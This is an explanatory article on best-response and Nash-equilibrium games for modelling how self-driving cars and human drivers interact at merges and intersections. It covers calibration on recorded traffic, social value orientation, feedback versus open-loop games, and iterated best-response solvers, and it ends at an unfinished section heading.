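# Best-response games between self-driving cars and human drivers: Nash equilibria calibrated on traffic data

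## Why a self-driving car has to model how other drivers respond

A best-response game is a mathematical model of two or more drivers whose choices affect one another. Each driver has a reward, a number that combines aims such as making progress, riding comfortably and keeping clear of other cars, and chooses the plan that gives the highest reward given what the others do. The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver can get a higher reward by changing only their own plan. Engineers calibrate these games by choosing reward parameters that make the model's output match recorded traffic. They use the calibrated games to forecast how people will drive around a self-driving car, and sometimes to choose what that car does. Most of the work concerns merges, lane changes and junctions without traffic lights, where drivers often have to settle who goes first.

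A car on a highway ramp is running out of lane, and a car in the nearest through lane is about to draw level with the gap that the merging car needs. If the through driver slows down, the merge is easy; otherwise, the merging car must brake and look for another gap. The through driver's choice depends partly on what the merging car does, and drivers make use of this. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, describe drivers who inch forward during a merge to find out whether a neighbour will yield or hold speed.

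### Predicting first, planning second

The older method leaves that dependence out. The software detects the surrounding cars, predicts a path for each, and then searches for a path of its own that avoids them all. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) call this the "pipeline" approach and note that the planning step treats the other cars as moving obstacles whose paths nothing can alter. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) describe prediction followed by planning as still the predominant order in modular driving systems.

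A self-driving car that forecasts traffic without considering its own plan implicitly assumes that nobody will react to it. This does no harm on an open road, but in dense traffic the predicted paths of the other cars cover every gap, so the planner finds no safe way in and waits. It then recalculates with nearly the same traffic and waits again. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) studied this failure, called the "freezing robot problem", in robots that move among pedestrians. Past a certain level of crowding, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe and stops, although a usable path typically exists.

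Trautman argued that the freezing occurs because the planner predicts each person separately, whereas people get through crowds by making room for one another. Earlier engineers had tried sharper models of each person or had capped the uncertainty by hand, but Trautman argued that vague forecasts had little to do with the problem. In 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall, a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best cooperative one. Pedestrians differ from cars, but Distelzweig and colleagues likewise conclude that in traffic, more accurate forecasts cannot make up for ignoring the link between the car's plan and the other drivers' behaviour.

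Early test cars had a similar problem on real roads. The Week, quoting *The New York Times*, described a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely while they kept inching forward. That car got stuck as much because it followed the rules too strictly as because of any forecast. *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice The Accidents* (Techdirt, 2015) quoted a report with a closer match, a Cadillac that had to join Interstate 395 near the Pentagon and cross three lanes within 150 yards. Its sensors detected the surrounding traffic, but the software had no basis for predicting that anyone would make room, and the person supervising the car took over.

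Mustafa and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by running several planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator built on real driving logs. The planners all used the same learned predictor and search method, and differed only in how they combined prediction and planning. The simulated neighbours ranged from cooperative to stubborn. The planner that predicted first and planned second completed 37.5% of merges into an adjacent lane. Their own planner, which forecasts several possible reactions to each manoeuvre it considers, completed 75%. When merging from a ramp, the predict-first planner was more cautious but no safer. It took 11.5 seconds on average and collided in 10% of runs, while their planner took 8.3 seconds and had no collisions.

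The samples are small, at 20 runs per planner, and a formula controlled the other cars. The winning planner was also not an equilibrium game, and Mustafa and colleagues fault such games for the computation they require and for assuming that people are rational. Three simpler planners also let the forecast depend on the car's own plan, and they collided in 15 to 25% of the ramp merges, more often than the planner that ignored reactions. These planners relied on the other driver yielding. Modeling other drivers' responses can keep a car from being too timid, but it can also make the car dangerous if the model is wrong.

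### One merge written as a game

Game theory has terms for describing how two drivers respond to each other. The drivers are the players, and each has two actions, to go or to wait. For the merging driver, going means moving into the gap and waiting means holding back on the ramp. For the through driver, going means keeping speed and closing the gap, and waiting means easing off to open it. Each driver receives a numerical reward in each of the four possible outcomes. In this example, a driver earns 2 for going while the other waits, 0 for waiting while the other goes, −1 if both wait and lose time, and −10 if both go. The table lists the merging driver's reward first.

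| | Through driver goes | Through driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| **Merging driver waits** | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |

A best response is the action that gives a driver the highest reward when the other driver's action is fixed. If the through driver goes, the merging driver gets −10 from going and 0 from waiting, so waiting is the best response. If the through driver waits, the merging driver gets 2 from going and −1 from waiting, so going is the best response. The through driver has the same rewards with the roles reversed, so neither action is always best for either driver. Lin and Tian (2025) observe in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* that this is usual in traffic.

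A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each driver's action is a best response to the other's. In symbols, if *u*ᵢ is driver *i*'s reward, the pair (*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) is an equilibrium when *u*₁(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂\*) for every action *s*₁ open to driver 1, and likewise for driver 2. Two cells of the table are equilibria. In one, the merging driver goes and the through driver waits. Switching alone would lower the merging driver's reward from 2 to −1, or the through driver's from 0 to −10. In the other, the roles are reversed, and again neither driver would gain by switching alone. Both going is not an equilibrium because either driver would do better by waiting, and both waiting is not one because either could raise their reward from −1 to 2 by going.

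There is also an equilibrium in which the drivers act at random. Let the through driver go with probability *p*. The merging driver then expects

- from going: −10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 12*p*
- from waiting: 0·*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = *p* − 1

The merging driver randomises only when these two expected payoffs are equal, because otherwise the driver would choose the option with the larger one. Setting 2 − 12*p* = *p* − 1 gives *p* = 3/13, or about 23%. By symmetry, the merging driver also goes with probability 3/13. Both then go with probability (3/13)², about 5%, and both wait with probability (10/13)², about 59%. In the remaining 36% of cases, one goes and the other waits. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff is −10/13, about −0.77, which is worse than the payoff of 0 from giving way every time in an equilibrium where the other driver always goes.

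The four numbers alone do not determine which of the three equilibria a given pair of drivers will reach. They do determine the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium, which are sensitive to the values chosen. If the penalty for a collision is 100 instead of 10, each driver goes with probability 3/103, about 3%, and both wait 94% of the time. Forecasts based on invented rewards are therefore arbitrary, which is why so much of the work goes into estimating rewards from recordings.

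The same table shows why predicting first goes wrong. Suppose the merging car's software assigns the through driver a fixed probability *q* of going. By the arithmetic above, going is worthwhile only if *q* is below 3/13, or about 23%. In heavy traffic most through drivers hold their speed, so *q* stays well above that threshold and the car waits for as long as the traffic lasts. If the through car runs the same software, both wait and both get −1, which is not an equilibrium. A fixed *q* leaves out that the through driver is watching the merging car and that, once it has visibly committed to going, the through driver's best response is to wait.

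This kind of commitment defines a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which one driver commits to an action and the other responds. If the merging driver leads and goes, the follower gets −10 for going and 0 for waiting, so the follower waits and the leader earns 2. If the leader waits, the follower goes and the leader earns 0. The leader therefore goes, which leaves a single outcome. The leader need not be the car in front. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) require only that one driver has priority in acting, as a driver who starts a lane change typically does. The risk is that both drivers take themselves for the leader and both go.

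### From videotaped ramps to the car's own planner

Traffic engineers modelled merging as a game well before anyone built such a model into a car. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) objected that earlier studies considered only how through traffic affects the merging car. Through drivers often change lanes to make way, so the merging car affects them too. Kita modelled the pair as a two-person game that was non-cooperative, meaning that the drivers make no binding agreement, and non-zero-sum, meaning that one driver's gain need not be the other's loss. In the abstract of a related paper, *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita adds that the drivers could play mixed strategies, as in the 3/13 solution above. The data came from videotapes of a real ramp.

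The model had obvious limits. It kept speeds constant during the merge and gave the drivers perfect information, as Kang and Rakha (2020) note in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*. Yoo and Langari raise an objection that also applies to every later model. The other driver may be weighing something the game leaves out, and then has no reason to act as the solution predicts.

Later work based the payoffs more closely on recorded traffic. In the 2007 model of Liu and colleagues, as Kang and Rakha describe it, the merging driver tries to minimize time in the acceleration lane and the through driver tries to avoid changing speed. Liu and colleagues estimated the payoffs with two nested calculations. The inner one finds the equilibrium for a trial set of payoffs, and the outer one adjusts the payoffs to bring that equilibrium closer to what drivers did. Kang and Rakha applied the same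 method to merges on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, using NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories. In their model, the merging driver can change lanes, wait for the through car to pass, or overtake it, and the through driver can yield or block. The model's predictions matched the drivers' choices about 86% of the time.

All of these games output a choice, such as "merge" or "yield", but no vehicle acted on it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the idea into a self-driving car's planner. They approximated the human driver as someone who plans optimally for a reward, which they inferred from demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, and the car took the driver's predicted reaction into account when choosing its path. In one of their examples, a planner that treats the person as a moving obstacle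 merges behind them, while one that expects the person to brake merges ahead. The optimisation also led the car to back up slightly at an intersection to get a person to proceed first, though nobody had programmed such a signal.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, the fuller account by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), reports that the planner was also more efficient than one that treats people as obstacles. It achieved this by solving the game approximately, with the car as leader and the person as follower. Fisac and colleagues objected that this merely reverses the pipeline's mistake of having the car adapt fully to the human. The new planner assumes that the human adapts fully to the car and never tries to influence it, which can make the car drive too aggressively.

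In 2019, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues dropped the fixed leader in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. The solution to their game is a Nash equilibrium over whole trajectories, in which each driver's plan is a best response to the others' plans. They learned the drivers' rewards from the NGSIM recordings and gave each driver an angle, called social value orientation, that expresses how much weight the driver gives to someone else's reward. In one simulated test, the car has to turn left across congested oncoming traffic, where it could wait indefinitely for an empty road. It lets two selfish drivers pass, predicts that a third will slow down, and turns in front of that one.

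### Predicting, planning and simulating

Researchers use these games for three different purposes, and success in one is weak evidence of success in another. When the purpose is to predict people, every reward in the game belongs to a human driver, and the modeller has to infer it. The test is whether the equilibrium matches what drivers did.

In planning, unlike in prediction, one of the rewards belongs to the car, and its designers choose it. Fisac and colleagues stress that solving a game does not in itself make a car pushy; that depends on how much weight the designers' reward gives to comfort and other people's safety. Prediction and planning can share one calculation, since the equilibrium that Schwarting and colleagues compute contains both the car's own controls and a forecast for everyone else. But a planner has to be judged on what happens after the car acts and people react to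 it, which no recording contains. Accurate forecasts do not guarantee a good result there. Distelzweig and colleagues report that modern trajectory predictors, though accurate, have so far brought only marginal benefit to interactive planning.

In traffic simulation, the model drives all the interacting cars, so its errors compound. Researchers usually test whether the traffic as a whole looks realistic. Yoo and Langari compared their simulated crashes and near-crashes with those in a US study of 100 instrumented cars and found similar proportions, though they called the match only qualitative. Kang and Rakha tested two versions of their game, one that treats each moment afresh and one that carries payoffs over from earlier rounds. The two performed almost the same on recorded merges, but the version with a memory did better in simulation, because closely matched drivers who decide afresh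 at every step can keep changing their minds about who goes first.

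## Building the game: motion, rewards and concern for others

When each driver can only go or wait, the game can predict who passes first, but a separate model has to predict the motion, such as how hard the other driver brakes and how wide a gap opens. In a dynamic game, which engineers also call a differential game, each driver chooses the steering and acceleration for every moment of the next few seconds. Those choices determine both the motion and who passes first, so the game needs no separate motion model.

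In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a game for human drivers at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Every car is a player with its own driving style. They use the Nash equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves, without claiming that drivers solve games in their heads.

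### From two actions to a few seconds of motion

Four numbers describe each car at any moment: two for its position, *x* and *y*, one for its heading *θ*, and one for its speed *v*. Together they make up the car's state. The driver controls two things, the curvature *κ* of the path (through the steering wheel) and the acceleration *a*. A simple vehicle model turns these controls into motion:

- *x* changes at the rate *v* cos *θ*
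- *y* changes at the rate *v* sin *θ*
- *θ* changes at the rate *v κ*
- *v* changes at the rate *a*

Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, so a curvature of 0.1 per metre means a circle with a radius of 10 metres. A car on that circle at 5 m/s turns half a radian, about 29 degrees, per second. The model leaves out skidding, which matters little in ordinary city driving. Khakpour and colleagues limit braking to 6 m/s² and acceleration to 3.5 m/s², and set a minimum turning radius of 4 metres. Every movement in their recordings falls within these limits.

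The computer advances the cars in steps of a tenth of a second. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² covers one metre in the first step and slows to 9.8 m/s. A five-second plan has 50 steps with two controls in each, so a driver now chooses 100 numbers instead of choosing between two actions.

The horizon is how far ahead in time a driver plans. Khakpour and colleagues used a five-second horizon for simulated cars that replanned as they drove. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021), a solver for games of this kind, used three seconds for a merge. A driver with a short horizon cannot see the benefit of a manoeuvre that pays off later, but a longer horizon requires more computation and a forecast that reaches further ahead.

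Each plan has a total cost, the reward with its sign reversed:

*J*ᵢ = (cost of driver *i*'s final state) + (sum over the horizon of driver *i*'s running cost)

The equilibrium condition is the same as in the two-action game, except that drivers choose whole plans instead of single actions. Let *U*ᵢ be driver *i*'s plan and *U*₋ᵢ be everyone else's plans. The starred plans are an equilibrium when *J*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ\*, *U*₋ᵢ\*) ≤ *J*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ, *U*₋ᵢ\*) for every driver *i* and every plan *U*ᵢ that the driver could carry out.

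Each car has its own equations of motion, because one driver's steering does not physically move another car. The drivers are linked only through their objective functions and any rules about which plans they may choose.

### When one driver's plan limits another's

To prevent collisions, Le Cleac'h and colleagues draw a circle of radius *r* around each car and require the centres to stay at least 2*r* apart at every step. This changes the type of game, because each driver's options now depend on what the others do, whereas in an ordinary Nash game they are fixed. For example, a through driver can make new plans available to the merging driver by braking, or rule some out by accelerating.

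In a generalized Nash game, shared rules make the plans available to each driver depend on the other drivers' plans. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, write these rules as *h*(*s*ᵥ, *s*ₒ) ≤ 0, where *s*ᵥ is the automated car's plan and *s*ₒ the human driver's. The automated car may choose only plans that satisfy the rules given *s*ₒ, and the human driver only plans that satisfy them given *s*ᵥ. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each driver's plan is the best of those that the other drivers' plans allow.

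Shared rules can produce many equilibria. Suppose two cars are about to reach a merge point side by side and need 10 metres between them, and it is already clear that the through car will go first. The merging driver drops back by *m* metres, with a penalty of *m*²/2, and the through driver pulls ahead by *t* metres, with a penalty of *t*²/2. The rule is *m* + *t* ≥ 10. If the through driver pulls ahead by 4 metres, the merging driver must drop back by at least 6, and dropping back further would only increase the penalty. If the merging driver drops back by 6, the through driver does best to pull ahead by 4. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. So is a split of 9 and 1, as is every other split that adds up to 10.

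Le Cleac'h and colleagues found the same thing in a three-car simulation. They started from one equilibrium and nudged it in directions that kept it an equilibrium. In the two directions that accounted for most of the variation, one car gained at the expense of the others.

One way to pick a single solution is to compare how much each driver would gain if the rule were relaxed. In the example, if the required gap shrank slightly, the merging driver would gain *m* per metre and the through driver *t* per metre. Mathematicians call these rates Lagrange multipliers, and an equilibrium in which they are equal is a normalized equilibrium. Here, that means each driver adjusts by 5 metres. If the through driver minded adjusting twice as much, the merging driver would drop back by 6.7 metres and the through driver would pull ahead by 3.3. When the ALGAMES solver converges, it always reaches a normalized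 equilibrium, because it updates both drivers' multipliers in the same way. Le Cleac'h and colleagues see a notion of fairness in this, but the equality comes from the algorithm and is not evidence that people share the effort equally.

Khakpour and colleagues penalize closeness instead of forbidding it. Every driver can then choose any plan the car can physically carry out, so the game is again an ordinary Nash game. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that very large penalties cause numerical problems, and that with any finite penalty a driver can trade safety for a faster trip.

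### What a driver's cost contains

In the game of Khakpour and colleagues, the cost of the final state depends on how far the car is from its destination, how fast it is still moving and how far its heading is from the intended one. The running cost covers everything on the way. Some of it concerns only the driver's own trip:

- **Speed tracking.** The cost rises with the square of the difference between the car's speed and a reference speed. The reference moves from the car's initial speed towards the driver's preferred speed at 0.5 m/s², so that cars do not start abruptly. For a driver who enters at 4 m/s and prefers 8 m/s, this takes eight seconds.
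- **Lane keeping.** The cost rises with the square of the distance from a route drawn on the map, which consists of a straight approach, a smooth turn and a straight exit. Recorded drivers strayed from these routes by a median of 30 centimetres.
- **Control effort.** One part penalises braking and accelerating, and the other penalises sideways acceleration, which is *v*²*κ*. On a curve with a radius of 10 metres, going from 5 to 7 m/s raises sideways acceleration from 2.5 to 4.9 m/s² and nearly quadruples its cost.

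Smaller terms keep the car away from the road edge, stop it from reversing and discourage extreme speeds.

The remaining terms depend on the other cars. The leader, if there is one, is the nearest car ahead travelling in roughly the same direction and lane. Cars in other streams are potential conflicts.

For the leader, Khakpour and colleagues borrow the desired gap from the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow one another:

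desired gap = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill (2 metres), *T* is the time the driver leaves to the car ahead (1.9 seconds), Δ*v* is the speed at which the gap is closing, and *a* and *b* are a comfortable acceleration and deceleration (1.5 and 2 m/s²). A driver who follows at a steady 10 m/s wants 2 + 19 = 21 metres. If the leader is travelling at only 7 m/s, the last part adds 8.7 metres. The cost applies only when the actual gap is shorter than the desired one:

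gap cost = (*G*/2) × (shortfall in metres / 5)²

*G* is the driver's gap weight. The penalty is half of *G* when the gap is 5 metres too short and twice *G* when it is 10 metres too short. The penalty shrinks as the leader moves out of the follower's path.

For crossing traffic, the conflict term checks where both cars will be in 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds if neither changes speed or direction:

conflict cost = (*C*/6) × Σ exp(−*d*(*σ*)² / 2*R*²), summed over *σ* = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds

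*C* is the driver's conflict weight, *d*(*σ*) is the predicted distance between the cars after *σ* seconds, and *R* is 3 metres. Each exponential is 1 if the cars are predicted to be in the same place and falls quickly towards 0 as they get further apart. Suppose two cars approach at right angles, each at 10 m/s and 10 metres from the crossing point. The predicted distances between them are 7.1, 0 and 7.1 metres, the exponentials are 0.06, 1 and 0.06, and the cost is about 0.19*C*. If one car is 20 metres away instead, it arrives a second later and the cost falls by about 94%, to about 0.01*C*. Both drivers therefore have a reason to arrive at different times.

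The term depends on a forecast in which nobody reacts, much like the forecasts of older predict-first planners. But the game recalculates this forecast at every step along plans that do account for reactions, and the forecast covers only the next 1.5 seconds.

The contact barrier is a separate cost meant to keep cars from passing through each other. It begins when one car's centre comes within about 4.5 metres of another's lengthwise or 1.8 metres sideways, but it has a ceiling. With the standard settings, two cars that overlap completely add about 405 per second to each driver's cost. Braking at the limit of 6 m/s² adds 1,800 per second for a driver with an acceleration weight of 100, which is well within the range that Khakpour and colleagues allow. For that driver, a brief overlap can add less cost than an emergency stop. Nobody drives by that calculation, which illustrates the objection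 to using penalties in place of firm rules.

Finally, drivers see the other cars with a delay. The gap and conflict terms use the other car's position and speed from *τ* seconds earlier, while the driver's own state and the contact barrier are up to date. If a leader brakes suddenly, a driver with a one-second delay keeps responding to the old speed for another second. The same delay makes a leader travelling at a steady 10 m/s appear 10 metres closer than it really is, so a driver with a longer delay also leaves more room.

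Ten of these quantities vary from driver to driver:

| Parameter | What it governs | Range allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed weight | Cost of departing from the reference speed | 1 to 1,000 |
| Desired speed | Speed the driver prefers to cruise at | 1 to 15 m/s |
| Steering weight | Cost of sideways acceleration | 0.1 to 100 |
| Acceleration weight | Cost of braking and speeding up | 1 to 500 |
| Destination weight | Cost of ending away from the destination | 10 to 2,000 |
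| Final speed weight | Cost of still moving at the end | 1 to 500 |
| Final heading weight | Cost of ending at the wrong angle | 1 to 500 |
| Gap weight (*G*) | Cost of following too closely | 10 to 1,000 |
| Conflict weight (*C*) | Cost of predicted close approaches | 10 to 1,000 |
| Perception delay (*τ*) | Age of the driver's view of other cars | 0 to 3 seconds |

The weights multiply quantities in different units, so a larger weight does not by itself mean that a driver cares more about that aim. Everything else, including the 1.9-second following time, is the same for all drivers. The model therefore has to represent a habitual tailgater as a driver with a low gap weight, although a shorter following time would describe them more naturally. Khakpour and colleagues choose the ten values by fitting the game's output to each driver's recorded path.

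### Weighing another driver's reward

Every term in a driver's cost function concerns only that driver. A through driver in this game slows down to avoid an unpleasantly close approach, without considering the merging driver's delay. But people sometimes slow down for others when they could safely have continued. Schwarting and colleagues point to drivers who open gaps on highways or brake to let an oncoming car turn.

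Their social value orientation angle, *φ*, comes from psychology, where researchers measure it by having people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. It combines the two drivers' rewards into a utility, the quantity that the driver actually maximises:

utility = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × other driver's reward

When the angle *φ* is 0 degrees, only the driver's own reward counts, and at 90 degrees only the other driver's does. Suppose an oncoming driver can brake to let another driver turn left. Braking lowers the oncoming driver's reward by 1 and raises the turning driver's by 3, so it changes the oncoming driver's utility by −cos *φ* + 3 sin *φ*. This is positive when tan *φ* is greater than 1/3, or *φ* is above about 18 degrees. The table applies the formula to the four types that Schwarting and colleagues name.

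| Type | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on other's reward | Change in utility from braking | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | +3 | Yes |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | +1.41 | Yes |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.83 | No |

The types are points on a continuum. A driver at 20 degrees, closer to egoistic than to prosocial, would still brake here. The angle above which a driver brakes depends on the situation. If braking lowered the driver's own reward by 3 and raised the other driver's by only 1, the angle would have to exceed 72 degrees, and even a prosocial driver would keep going. An egoistic driver can also cooperate when both drivers benefit.

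Schwarting and colleagues cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic, or egoistic. They conclude that a model with social preferences should be more accurate than one in which everybody is selfish. But the studies measured how people share rewards, not how they drive.

The formula also requires both drivers' rewards to be on the same scale. If the modeller had valued the turning driver's saving at 1.5 instead of 3, the threshold would have been 34 degrees instead of 18. An estimated angle can therefore be interpreted only with the reward functions used to estimate it, and angles from different models are not directly comparable.

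*The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version of the same idea. In its example, a driver changing lanes minimises their own cost plus a "politeness" weight times the cost of a faster driver coming up behind in the other lane. Only the ratio of the weights on the two costs affects the driver's choice, so the politeness weight corresponds to the tangent of Schwarting's angle. The paper compares weights of 0 and 5, which correspond to angles of 0 and about 79 degrees, so its polite driver is close to a pure altruist, whose angle would be 90 degrees.

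*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating traffic scenarios, raises two objections to using a single angle. One is that it cannot distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own outcome and little about others', while a reckless driver cares little about either. With one angle, a lower weight on one reward means a higher weight on the other, so no angle describes a driver who neglects both. The objection is sound, but it applies less to a model in which the cost weights also vary by driver. Khakpour and colleagues could represent a reckless driver with low gap and conflict weights and no angle, but they would have many more numbers to estimate.

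The other objection is that drivers cannot see one another's goals. An oncoming driver does not know whether the turning driver is late for work, so they can show concern only for what is visible, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. The objection applies more to how rushed someone is than to where they are going, since a turn signal shows the next manoeuvre. But if much of the 3 in the example is saved time, an oncoming driver could easily misjudge it.

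The angle also may not measure a lasting trait. Schwarting and colleagues let it change during a manoeuvre, as the car updates its estimate from the other driver's motion. In one recorded merge, the through driver's angle starts out egoistic, becomes more prosocial as the driver drops back to open a gap, and returns to egoistic once the other car is in. The driver's character presumably did not change twice in a few seconds, so in cases like this the angle describes what the driver is doing at the moment. That helps with short forecasts but is of little use for predicting how the same person will behave at the next junction.

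*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates an angle at every moment from the motion of the two parties, and a driver's reward to self depends partly on how their speed compares with the human average. This angle summarises observed behaviour, so it is a different measurement from the angle of the same name in Schwarting's formula, which is a preference that produces the behaviour.

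Concern for others and concern for one's own safety can also lead to the same behavior. An oncoming driver who brakes may have a positive angle or just a high conflict weight. The two can be distinguished when the cars would pass well apart. A driver with only a high conflict weight then has no reason to slow down, but a prosocial driver may still do so to save the other a long wait.

### Plans fixed in advance and rules that react

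The modeller must also decide whether drivers can respond to what happens during the manoeuvre. In an open-loop game, each driver chooses every control for the whole horizon at the start and does not revise the plan, so the control at step *t* is a function of the first state, *u*ₜ = *γ*ₜ(*x*₁). In a feedback game, each driver chooses a rule that gives a control for any state that might arise and applies it at each step to the current state, *u*ₜ = *π*ₜ(*x*ₜ).

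For a driver alone on the road, open-loop and feedback paths differ only when something unforeseen happens, but *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) notes that with several players they generally differ even without disturbances. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), they often diverge greatly when the players' interests are not directly opposed, as in traffic.

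The two-action merge shows why if the payoffs stay the same but the merging driver acts first and the through driver a second later. If the through driver's fixed plan is to keep going, the merging driver's best response is to wait, which gives 0 instead of −10. The through driver's best response to that is to keep going, so the two plans form an open-loop equilibrium. But this equilibrium depends on the through driver planning to drive into the merging car if it doesn't wait.

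A feedback equilibrium rules this out, because each driver's rule has to be a best response from every situation, including those that never occur. This property is usually called subgame perfection, as in Di and Lamperski (2020), *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*. The through driver's rule must be to wait if the merging car has gone and to go if it has not. The merging driver therefore goes, as the leader does in a leader-follower game. The two games match here only because one driver acts first. When both act every tenth of a second, each can influence the other's next move and neither leads throughout.

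In an open-loop game, each driver expects the others to carry on as planned. A driver therefore has no reason to edge forward to make a neighbour yield. In a feedback game, drivers can anticipate and use one another's reactions, which is closer to how people merge in heavy traffic.

Replanning narrows the gap. In simulated merges, Le Cleac'h and colleagues re-solved the open-loop game about 69 times a second and carried out only the beginning of each plan, so the cars responded to what had just happened. Schwarting and colleagues also replan repeatedly from the current state. But each new plan still treats the other drivers' plans as fixed, so the car's actions are chosen without accounting for how those drivers might react to it later in the plan.

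Khakpour and colleagues use feedback rules, in which each driver has a planned control for every step and corrects it in proportion to how far the cars have departed from their expected positions, headings and speeds. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Tomlin and Peters, 2023) shows that feedback equilibria can express more complex behaviour than open-loop ones. It also notes that earlier methods for inferring drivers' costs from incomplete observations assumed open-loop play. That assumption could distort the inferred costs. For example, in an open-loop model, a driver who edges forward because the neighbour will yield may look like one who does not mind being close to other cars.

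Feedback rules require more of drivers, who must watch all the other cars at every step and know how everyone would respond even in situations that never arise. In their basic form, both kinds of game also assume that drivers know one another's cost functions, so neither explains why a driver would edge forward to find out whether another driver tends to yield.

Drivers often see some cars and not others. For example, a merging driver may miss a car in the blind spot whose driver can see the merging car. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how to model games in which each player observes only some of the others, and who observes whom can change from step to step. The paper derives equations for the equilibrium when costs are quadratic and motion is linear, and works through an example with three players. The method assumes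 that everyone knows from the start who will be able to see whom, but a driver who hasn't noticed a car in the blind spot doesn't know this.

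## Computing an equilibrium

Checking four cells was enough to find the equilibria of the two-action merge. When a driver's plan consists of 100 numbers, there are far too many plans to list. Each driver's best plan also depends on the other's, so neither can be found on its own. A solver can compute each driver's best plan in turn until no plan changes, or it can solve for all the plans at once.

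### Taking turns

Iterated best response begins with a guess at every driver's plan, often the solution from a moment earlier, and then works as follows:

1. Hold everyone else's plan fixed and compute the first driver's best response.
2. Put that plan in place of the old one and move on to the next driver, until everyone has had a turn.
3. Repeat the whole round until no plan changes.

Each turn is an ordinary planning problem for a single car. When a full round changes nothing, the plans form an equilibrium.

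A stripped-down merge shows how this can succeed or fail. Each driver chooses one number, *u*, for how hard they press for the gap: 1 is how they would drive on an empty road, and 0 is giving way completely. Driver 1's cost is (*u*₁ − 1)²/2 + *b u*₁*u*₂. The first part penalises holding back, the second penalises both drivers pressing at once, and *b* sets how much they get in each other's way. The cost is lowest where its slope, *u*₁ − 1 + *b u*₂, is zero. Driver 2's cost has the same form, so the best responses are

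*u*₁ = 1 − *b u*₂ and *u*₂ = 1 − *b u*₁

The table starts with driver 2 at 0 and lets driver 1 move first.

| Turn | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 1.5 | *b* = 1.5, no negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driver 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Driver 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Driver 2 | 0.625 | −1.625 | 0 |
| Driver 1 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 | 1 |

With *b* = 0.5, the numbers converge to the equilibrium at 2/3, and every turn halves their distance from it. With *b* = 1.5, the equilibrium is at 0.4, but every turn multiplies the distance by 1.5, so the numbers swing further away.

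Negative values have no meaning here, and excluding them stops the swings. Driver 1 then settles at 1 and driver 2 at 0. If driver 2 goes first instead, the result is (0, 1). Both outcomes are equilibria, so the order of the calculation, a programming detail, determines who gets the gap. The even split at 0.4 is also an equilibrium, but the drivers reach it by taking turns only if they start there. If both drivers start at 0 and update simultaneously, they both jump to 1, then both drop back to 0, and repeat this forever.

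Moving first in the calculation can also be a disadvantage. In the earlier example of a shared rule, two drivers had to open 10 metres between them. If neither has adjusted yet, the driver who goes first makes the whole 10-metre adjustment, and the other then has no reason to adjust.

Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles*, planned an ambulance's path through simulated traffic of up to 100 drivers in this way. The method isn't guaranteed to settle, though it did in their simulations. They found that it can also settle on an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. For example, the prosocial oncoming driver would lose 1 by braking and save a turning driver 3. But if the current guess has the turning driver waiting, that plan stays fixed while the oncoming driver chooses, so the oncoming driver would lose 1 by braking and help nobody.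 The oncoming driver therefore keeps going, and the turning driver's best response is to wait. To avoid this, they let each car plan during the first few rounds as though it also controlled some of the cars behind it, and then keep only its own part of the plan.

### When taking turns is sure to work

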